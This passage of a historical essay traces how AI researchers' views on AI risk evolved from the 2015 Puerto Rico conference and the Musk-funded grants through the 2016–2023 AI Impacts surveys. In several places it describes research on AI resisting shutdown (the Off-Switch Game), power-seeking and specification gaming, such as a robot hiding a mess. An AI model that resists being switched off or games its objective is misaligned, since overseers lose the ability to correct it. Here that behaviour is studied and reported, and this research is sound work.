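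Musk was one of many speakers. He appeared on the Sunday afternoon, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Bostrom, Selman and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder who helped pay for the conference. Other sessions covered jobs, legal liability and when human-level AI might arrive. The guests ranged from Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, to doctoral students such as Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt. The caption to the group photograph doesn't list LeCun, Hinton, Bengio, Ng or Etzioni.

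### A mild letter with famous signatures

The institute published its open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a week later, on 12 January. The signatories wrote that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and called for research to make it reliable as well as capable: "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The letter's most ominous phrase is "potential pitfalls". It does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", and the signatories did not ask for a regulator or a slowdown. Less than three months earlier, Musk had called AI probably the biggest existential threat and talked about summoning a demon.

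LeCun, Hinton, Bengio, Norvig and Etzioni were among the first 15 people to sign the letter. Toby Walsh also signed early, as did Ryan Calo, who mocked Musk's speech to the governors two years later. Musk is 37th on the list and Hawking 46th. Ng isn't among the early names. By the time AI Magazine reprinted the letter that winter, nearly 7,000 people had signed it.

In a longer article with the same title, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) listed what researchers could do. Much of the short-term work was familiar engineering, such as proving that a program meets its specification, or making sure that people can regain control if it goes wrong. They also wanted ways to check that the specification was the right one. Their example was a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Bostrom's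 sponsor makes the same mistake in specifying a goal, but with larger consequences.

Their case for the long-term work required only a non-negligible chance that machines would surpass people at most mental tasks. They compared the research to home insurance, which makes sense even if the house probably won't burn down. They also quoted a 1994 paper in which Etzioni and Daniel Weld warned that society would reject autonomous software unless somebody found a credible way to make it safe.

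The signatories had different reasons for signing. Selman, who helped write the letter, wanted to calm the public. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he said a takeover by superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and that "a few people" could study it. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible. Etzioni, according to Bloomberg, thought one-sided coverage of the risks was casting doubt on his field. The letter did not change that coverage much. The BBC incorrectly reported in its headline that experts had pledged to "rein in AI research".

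A signature is therefore weak evidence that someone thought a catastrophe plausible. Someone concerned only with the safety of self-driving cars could have signed. Suleyman signed in January and by June was calling existential risk a "real distraction". Etzioni also signed, and later wrote that experts saw no threat from superintelligence. But the signatories did publicly accept that work on making AI do what people intend was worth starting now. Horvitz and Selman's panel had also seen value in such research in 2009, but it had wanted to tell the public how comfortable scientists were.

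### Where Musk's money went

On 15 January, three days after the letter came out, Musk promised the institute $10 million. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in a statement reprinted in Siegel (2015), *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. "I agree with them." Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, likewise says the researchers' agreement moved Musk to donate. On this account the experts influenced Musk, but they can't have been the source of his worry, since he had been voicing it for months. More likely, they convinced him that there were serious people to fund.

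The call for proposals, issued a week after the gift, was much bolder than the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) repeats, almost word for word, the line from Hawking's *Independent* article about the biggest event in human history and possibly the last. The institute gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". It wanted projects that ordinary funders would find too speculative or too far from the mainstream, and offered roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a project and up to $1.5 million for a research centre.

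Nearly 300 applicants responded, and on 1 July the institute announced 37 awards worth about $7 million. The centre, shared between Oxford and Cambridge, was to get $1.5 million, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. The other awards averaged about $150,000 each, enough to employ a young researcher for a year or two.

The recipients included Dietterich, Francesca Rossi, who was president of the field's main international conference, and Manuela Veloso, a past president of the AAAI. They accepted Musk's money despite his talk of demons. Russell, Christiano and the Oxford researcher Owain Evans led projects on how machines could learn what people value. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also won a grant, so researchers outside universities competed for the same money as the profession's leaders. The Future of Life Institute,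 which distributed Musk's gift, distanced itself from fears of killer robots. Its president, Max Tegmark, objected to the *Terminator* scenario because "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

Some of the recipients' later papers dealt directly with the problems behind Musk's warnings. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two Berkeley colleagues asked when a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot is considering an action and doesn't know its value to the owner, *u*, which may be negative. It has three choices:

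- It can act at once, with an expected value of E[*u*].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and let the owner decide. If the owner stops it exactly when *u* is negative, the expected value is E[max(*u*, 0)].

The last value is never lower than the other two. If *u* is equally likely to be +10 or −8, acting at once is worth 1 on average, and letting the owner decide is worth 5. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone. But a robot that is certain of *u* gains nothing by asking, and if the owner often makes mistakes, asking can be worse than acting. The result identifies an assumption behind Bostrom's claim that machines will tend to resist being switched off, but doesn't refute the claim. The assumption is that the machine is sure of its goal, and engineers might be able to change that.

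In 2017, Evans and colleagues tried a more practical approach, in which a person watched a program learn to play Atari games and blocked its disastrous moves until a second program learned to block them. This method prevented every disaster in the simple cases and reduced the number in harder ones. Dietterich's group worked on classifiers that raise an alarm when shown a kind of object missing from their training data.

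Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 to Musk's money, published an account of the programme in 2015, describing it as the first call for proposals explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI risk. It thought some winners, though perhaps not most, would probably have found money elsewhere. Some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, possibly because the grants were small for the effort of applying. Deep learning was also "somewhat under-represented" among the winners, a serious gap because it was the technology that later changed Bengio's and Hinton's minds.

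### Dietterich and Horvitz reply

Dietterich gave the best direct testimony that the publicity helped. In March 2015 he told Oregon State University, where he taught, that people had long discussed the risks of AI "in a few small, academic circles" and that the subject was now getting "long-overdue attention". He called the attention and the funding a very important step. He won one of the grants four months later, so he had an interest in praising the programme, but he did not adopt Musk's view of the danger and said that machines becoming self-aware and exterminating people was more science fiction than fact.

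He and Horvitz gave their own view twice that year. In January, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, described three kinds of risk and placed AI doomsday closer to science fiction than to science. By October, when Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, addressed computer scientists in the profession's main magazine, they had dropped the remark about science fiction and listed five:

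- bugs in AI software, especially when a system meets a situation its designers did not foresee;
- cyberattacks, including tampering with the data a system learns from;
- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a machine carries out an order too literally, like a car that drives at 125 mph because its passenger asked to reach the airport as quickly as possible;
- shared control, since a pilot who suddenly takes over from an autopilot may not know what is going on;
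- effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

They wrote that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence were variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. This put Bostrom's problem on the same list as ordinary engineering faults and made it much easier for computer scientists to take seriously.

Dietterich and Horvitz, like Bengio, thought computational complexity made an intelligence explosion unlikely, but they accepted that a system redesigning itself might make "significant jumps in competencies". They urged computer scientists to keep studying the loss of control, even if it seemed very unlikely and a long way off, and to put more of their effort into the five nearer problems.

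Newspapers had already cast Horvitz as the man who contradicted Hawking. In a video for an award in January, he said of losing control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* set this against Gates's warning, and City AM ran the headline *There is nothing to fear from the rise of artificial intelligence*. In his next sentence, Horvitz said people would be "very proactive" about how they used AI systems. He expected a good outcome because he expected people to work for it, as he was already doing. Readers who saw only the headlines would have grouped him with Ng and Zuckerberg. The Irish Times' *Web Log*, however, reported the risks that he and Dietterich had listed.

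### Safety becomes a machine learning topic

The NIPS conference that December held a symposium on AI's effects on society. Its three organisers, Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan, had all been at the Puerto Rico meeting, and Krakovna and others from the Future of Life Institute helped. Almost 4,000 people attended NIPS that year, nearly twice as many as in 2014, so the audience was far larger than a meeting on AI risk could have attracted.

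Some of the debate was technical and didn't require agreement on whether AI might kill everyone. LeCun thought the main advantage of an interpretable network was that it would be more robust, and that better learning methods would provide this anyway. Percy Liang of Stanford answered that researchers needed to explain to everyone else what their systems were doing. Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft pointed out that nobody had defined interpretability properly.

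Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and two colleagues took the same approach in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016. They illustrated five problems with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it would take longer, or cover a mess so that it no longer sees any dirt. It has to learn what its owner wants without asking constantly, and to experiment without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits that were safe in an office might also be dangerous in a factory.

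"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions superintelligence mainly to set it aside. Its six authors thought that extreme scenarios led to "unnecessarily speculative discussions", and that researchers could study accidents without them. The publicity helped the authors because by 2016 nearly everyone in machine learning had heard that AI might be dangerous, so they could offer a more precise version of a familiar worry. It also meant that they had to show they weren't repeating Musk.

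In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar. CSER (2017), the Cambridge centre on existential risk, called it a sequel to Puerto Rico. LeCun, Bengio and Etzioni came this time, as did Musk. The participants drew up 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. One is that people must plan for the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. This wording goes well beyond "potential pitfalls", but LeCun, who signed the principles, could still accept it, because someone who thinks the expected impact is tiny need not plan very much.

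### Which steps needed a celebrity

The Puerto Rico conference would probably have happened without Musk. According to Popular Science, the institute had been planning it for at least six months, which means since early July 2014 at the latest, and Musk first tweeted about Bostrom's book in August. Tallinn, who was rich but not famous, helped to pay for it. Other work was also under way. Horvitz (2014) traces Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* back to the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009. Russell was already arguing his case, and Shane Legg had worked on the theory of superintelligent machines for his doctorate before he co-founded DeepMind.

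The celebrities' effect on the letter is harder to judge. Tegmark and Russell could have written it without them, but fewer leaders of the field might have signed. Selman wanted to calm a panic and Etzioni wanted to defend AI's reputation, and neither would have had much reason to do so if Musk and Hawking had kept quiet. The celebrities may have helped by annoying researchers who thought the warnings were overblown, since those researchers responded by promising to work on safety.

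Without Musk, similar money might have arrived soon afterwards. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff was in Puerto Rico before Musk made his gift. The foundation named AI risk a priority in March 2015, and in August 2016 it gave more than $5 million to a new centre at Berkeley led by Russell. If it would have done this without Musk, he brought forward the first large round of academic funding by perhaps a year or two. The institute's reviewers ranked the finalists, so somebody could estimate how much that mattered by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and counting how many in each group were still working on safety five years later.

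No such comparison exists for publicity, and the most detailed account from someone it reached is mixed. Matthew Rahtz, the student in Zürich whom the warnings had made uneasy, thought Bostrom's book had made people begin to take research on long-term risk seriously. Musk, Hawking and Gates then passed the message to a wider audience. Rahtz thought this was useful but had also led people to believe that the worriers expected superintelligence soon. He cited a January 2017 report by scientists advising the US Department of Defense, who called talk of existential threats "at best uninformed" because they saw no sign of a revolution in general AI. He also thought the headlines had put some researchers on the defensive and made work on AI risk look "something of a silly thing".

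Rahtz proposed more grants, to show other researchers that the subject was respectable, and more meetings like Asilomar. He repeated a story from that conference about a postdoc who had hidden his study of AI risk from his professor, then learned that the professor had been studying it in secret too. The story is third-hand, but it describes an embarrassment that a meeting of eminent people can remove. Musk's presence may have helped attract those people, though his speeches may have contributed to the embarrassment. Rahtz himself was not put off. He was already interested in safe reinforcement learning when he wrote the article, and he later worked on it at DeepMind.

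## How researchers' opinions changed, 2016–2026

If Hawking, Musk and Gates made researchers less willing to accept concerns about AI, researchers should have been more dismissive in 2015 and 2016 than before, and become more receptive only as the headlines faded. If the celebrities had little influence, opinions should have changed with the technology, with no jump or dip around 2014 and a rise in acceptance once machines could write essays and hold conversations. If the celebrities helped, acceptance should have risen by 2016, before the technology gave researchers much reason to change their minds.

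The effect should also depend on the kind of acceptance. Researchers can judge for themselves whether the risk is plausible, so the speaker's name should matter least to that judgment. Whether the risk is worth working on now depends on how near it seems and whether there is anything useful to do, so Musk's grants and better AI could both have persuaded more researchers that it was. Embarrassment is most likely to affect willingness to speak in public. If the stigma was strong, researchers should have admitted in anonymous surveys to worries they would not express under their own names.

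### The same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023

The best evidence on whether researchers find the risk plausible and worth working on comes from surveys by Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, who have asked authors at leading AI conferences nearly identical questions in several different years. In 2016, 352 of the 1,634 people they contacted replied (22%), according to Slate Star Codex. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 replies from about 4,271 people (17%) in summer 2022. The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

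In October 2023 Grace's team offered each respondent $50 and invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. They received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses (15%), according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In every round they put most questions to only a random part of the sample, to keep the survey short.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defined high-level machine intelligence as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's, which covered only most jobs. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist one day, and then assign probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

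Another set of questions began with an argument from Stuart Russell's essay *Of myths and moonshine*. Russell writes that the main concern is a machine's skill at pursuing a goal that may not match human values, rather than "spooky emergent consciousness". He adds that a capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources, and concludes that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The team then asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem, how valuable it was to work on the problem at the time compared with other problems in AI, and how hard the problem was.

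*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compared the three rounds. The 2016 answers about Russell's argument come from Slate Star Codex.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an "extremely good" outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Russell's argument points at a problem that is at least moderately important | 70% | 82% | 86% |
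| The problem is very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Working on it today is less or much less valuable than work on other AI problems | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| Working on it today is as valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| Working on it today is more or much more valuable | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| Society should give AI safety research more or much more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
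| An argument for an intelligence explosion is more than 60% likely to be broadly correct | 29% | 33% | 29% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

### Important, but not yet

In 2016, 70% of respondents thought Russell had identified at least a moderately important problem, and 63% thought working on it was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. The same people answered both questions, so at least 33% held both opinions. Andrew Ng had taken roughly this position at NIPS the year before.

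Scott Alexander found the combination odd. On Slate Star Codex he compared these researchers to people who agree that the poor need food more than they themselves need luxuries, but who keep buying luxuries because giving them up would be a lot of work and make them "look really weird". Embarrassment may well explain why researchers didn't change careers, but it is a weaker explanation for their anonymous answers about how valuable the work is. A simpler explanation is timing. The respondents expected high-level machine intelligence to be about 45 years away, and someone can reasonably rank a real but distant problem below problems that are causing trouble now.

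In 2016, after nearly two years of headlines about demons and killer robots, most respondents still accepted the argument when they read it in Russell's words, which is evidence against a severe setback. But the question named Russell, one of the field's most credible messengers, so the result can't show how researchers would have received the same paragraph from Musk, or whether 80% would have agreed if Musk had kept quiet.

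Anonymous and public opinion were similar. Most of the well-known sceptics said in public that the danger was too distant to deserve much attention, and most anonymous respondents in 2016 thought much the same. Strong stigma should have led many more people to rate work on the danger as urgent in private, but only 8% rated it more valuable than other work.

Grace's team also asked what people misunderstood about AI when they worried about its risks. AI Impacts sorted the 74 written answers into categories, with some answers in more than one. The most common complaint, from 13 respondents, was that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress. Eleven objected to the idea of AI controlling people or fighting them. Seven blamed fiction and five blamed poor reporting. Few respondents used the question to complain about Musk's speeches; there was no category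 for celebrities, although a few of the 12 answers filed under "other" may have mentioned them.

### A rise before ChatGPT

The largest measured change came between 2016 and 2022. The share of respondents who rated work on Russell's problem as less valuable than other work fell from 63% to 40%, and the share who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% to 68%. Only 167 people answered the priority question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but that increase is about four times the difference chance would typically produce with samples of that size.

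Answers to the question about priority probably understate the change. The question was whether society should do more than it was already doing, and by 2022 universities and companies were doing much more safety research than in 2016. So a respondent who wanted "more" in 2022 wanted a higher total than one who gave the same answer in 2016.

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds mainly because they came to expect powerful AI much sooner. That can't be the main explanation for the rise up to 2022, because the forecast date barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and researchers who had once seen nothing useful to do about AI risk could now see colleagues publishing on it at the main conferences. Musk had funded some of the early work. The surveys can't separate the effect of better AI from the effect of a more respectable research field,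 because both changes happened over the same six years.

After ChatGPT, the forecast moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. Yet Grace and colleagues found that respondents' average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The share who rated work on Russell's problem at least as valuable as other work rose from 60% to 70%, but the share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority barely rose from its 2022 level. In the year when Hinton and Bengio became much more worried, researchers in general came to expect powerful AI sooner but did not become more afraid of it.

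Researchers were also no more convinced of an intelligence explosion, the step in Bostrom's case that critics attacked most. In 2023 the team asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. The median respondent thought only one, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not. Russell's paragraph includes a claim very close to the idea that AI systems would take such actions, so some of the 86% who endorsed his argument in 2023 had probably accepted only the part about badly specified goals.

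Many respondents accepted the argument but still disliked the public alarm. In 2023, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research, down from 59% in 2022. When asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower than the current rate and 38% chose faster. Musk had asked the governors for a regulator that could slow everyone down, and about a third of researchers now preferred a slower pace, though the question did not mention a regulator.

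### What other teams found

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2019, and 524 of the 2,652 they contacted took part. According to Grace and colleagues, the median respondent in 2019 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 2%, compared with 5% in both 2016 and 2022. But Zhang's team had reworded many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, and AI Impacts warned that much of the 2019 data could not be compared directly with its own.

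In 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who publish on computational linguistics, the branch of AI that deals with human language and that produced ChatGPT. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the researchers the team wanted to reach. Of these respondents, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", and 64% disagreed. The result is hard to compare with that of AI Impacts, which seemed to find more concern that summer, because the questions differed. Michael's team set a deadline, required that the machine's own decisions cause the disaster, and did not ask respondents to assume that machines would outperform people at everything. Someone who put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% might also not call it "plausible".

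Computer science professors seemed more optimistic still in a 2023 poll by the Generation Lab, an American polling firm. Of the 216 polled, 72% were optimistic about where people "will land with AI in the end", and 17% were pessimistic. In a 2022 forecasting project, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the AI experts in a group of 59 specialists in AI and other catastrophic risks, and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters.

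These results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers can expect a good outcome and still fear an unlikely bad one. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. A newspaper could accurately report either that most AI researchers are optimistic or that most see a serious chance of disaster.

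### Opinion since 2024

Grace ran a fourth round in 2024. She described its results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, so the 2023 figures remain the latest published in the series.

The Pew Research Center surveyed AI experts and the American public in 2024 and published the results the next year as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public, and 15% were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public. Most of the experts (76%) expected AI to benefit them personally. The experts were much less worried than the public about lost jobs, but equally worried about bias and slightly more worried about inaccurate information.

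The answers concern AI in ordinary life, so they reveal little about the experts' views on extinction or loss of control, but they are evidence against the idea that the experts had become pessimistic in general. Even so, some 55% of the experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The figure was 60% among those at universities and 39% among those at private companies.

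Severin Field asked experts more directly about catastrophe in a 2025 survey. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. At least 19% must have agreed with both statements, even though Field defined general intelligence as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Some experts therefore still held both opinions nine years after AI Impacts' first survey. Field also found that 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 35% that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI.

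Field's most distinctive finding is that many experts knew little about AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, or knew only its name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. The least concerned experts knew the least about such ideas. They were also more likely to see future AI as a tool without goals of its own and to think that an off switch would be enough.

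Reading more about safety might make some sceptics worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it, and a researcher who thinks the subject is empty has little reason to learn its vocabulary. Field's sample also included a group at one extreme, the safety researchers, who made up about 9% of respondents and came mostly from a fellowship in AI safety. On a five-point scale, they rated the statement about turning AI off at 1.3, against 2.9 for the academics. Grace and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in 2023. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9% chance of extinction or something similar, while those who had thought little about it gave 5%. Grace and colleagues warned that worry may have led people to think about the subject, not the other way round.

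*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) is a Delphi study of 272 international experts. In a Delphi study, a chosen panel answers in rounds, and members can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. The method is good for finding out what specialists think after reflection, but such a panel can't substitute for a random sample of AI researchers.

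### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, who had welcomed the new attention to AI's risks in 2015, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought people could use almost any answer to such questions to support alarming conclusions, and that few respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

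The assumption inflates one of the figures. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do, puts the actual risk from them at 2.5%. But in 2023 the team also asked, without that assumption, for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median was again 5%. It was still 5% when they limited the question to the next 100 years.

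Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, complaining that the questions didn't say how extinction would happen. One version of the question did mention a mechanism, people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median answer was higher, at 10%. This is illogical, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The same thing happened in 2022, and AI Impacts suggested then that the cause could be chance or a known bias that makes a specific story seem more likely than a general one. Chance is a weaker explanation now that the result has appeared twice, the second time with much larger samples.

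Dietterich is right to distrust the exact numbers. Respondents gave dates about 70 years apart for when machines could do every task and when they could do every job, though the two are nearly the same. Karger's team found that members of the public gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events such as death by lightning. Grace replies that this effect has appeared only once, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would more likely have answered 0% or 1% than 5%.

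His objection applies less to the trend. The team asked about Russell's argument in the same way each time, without a counterargument, so the wording can't explain why the share who rated the work less valuable fell from 63% in 2016 to 30% in 2023. Grace also told Scientific American that it was worth having at least one survey establish whether most researchers considered the risk a real concern. Etzioni's 2016 conclusion shows why such a survey was useful, because he had inferred experts' views on danger from a question about dates.

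### Who replied

About five in six of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2022 and 2023 did not answer its surveys. If those who care about AI risk were much more likely to reply, the results would overstate researchers' concern. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face who ignored her invitation, suspected that the survey attracted junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard".

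She was right about seniority, since authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average author. But 59% of the highly cited authors who responded gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. The invitation from Grace's team also described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of people who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace adds that the median stays at 5% even among people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and who are therefore unlikely to be activists.

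Selective response could still have affected the trend. The 2016 results became famous, so by 2022 more people may have recognised the survey and answered because they cared about its subject. The 2023 round partly tests this, because the team added authors from four conferences and journals it had not surveyed before, who had less reason to recognise the survey. Their opinions were very similar to those of authors from the original two conferences. Other surveys are more exposed to this problem. Grace notes that a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had 53% more respondents than hers but a response rate of only 4%.

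### A changing population

The surveys sampled different people. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their research area for five years, so they had entered it in about 2018, after Musk's speech to the governors and his quarrel with Zuckerberg. Average opinion in the field can therefore change even if nobody changes their mind, as older researchers retire and students arrive who have always known AI safety as a research topic.

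Researchers who had been in their field for at least ten years in 2023 were working in it before the warnings. Of these, 51% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among those with at least twenty years' experience, the share was 48%. Lasting annoyance at the headlines may have contributed to these lower shares, but researchers with twenty years' experience had read the same headlines in 2014 as colleagues with ten. Age, or the memory of earlier disappointments in AI, explains the pattern at least as well.

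AI Impacts also tried to track how individual researchers' opinions changed. In 2022 the team contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or Zhang's 2019 survey, and gave them questions they had answered before. Comparing their answers could show whether overall opinion shifted because researchers changed their minds or because new people entered the field, but the team published no findings from this comparison with the main 2022 results.

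### How a rise can follow a setback

Grace's team first asked its questions in 2016, about two years after the warnings began. There are no answers to the same questions from early 2014, so the later rise is consistent with any view of how much the celebrities influenced researchers. The table gives three invented histories of the share of researchers who rate work on Russell's problem at least as valuable as other work. Only the 2016 and 2022 figures are real.

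| Invented history | Early 2014 | 2016 (measured) | 2022 (measured) | 2022 if the celebrities had kept quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The celebrities set acceptance back | 45% | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| They mattered little | 34% | 36% | 60% | 60% |
| They helped | 25% | 36% | 60% | 50% |

In the history with a setback, the warnings put off about a fifth of the researchers who had valued the work, and better AI later persuaded more researchers than the warnings had put off. Anyone who looked only at the surveys would see a steady rise and might credit Musk with it. The last column matters even more than the missing baseline, because acceptance could have risen every year since 2014 and still be lower than it would have been without him.

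The closest baseline is Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013. The 29 highly cited authors in that survey gave a median 5% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within two years of reaching human level, and a 50% chance within thirty. AI Impacts' respondents gave 10% and 50% in 2016. These figures show no sign of a collapse, but they measure belief in superintelligence, not concern about it, and they come from different groups using different definitions of human-level AI.
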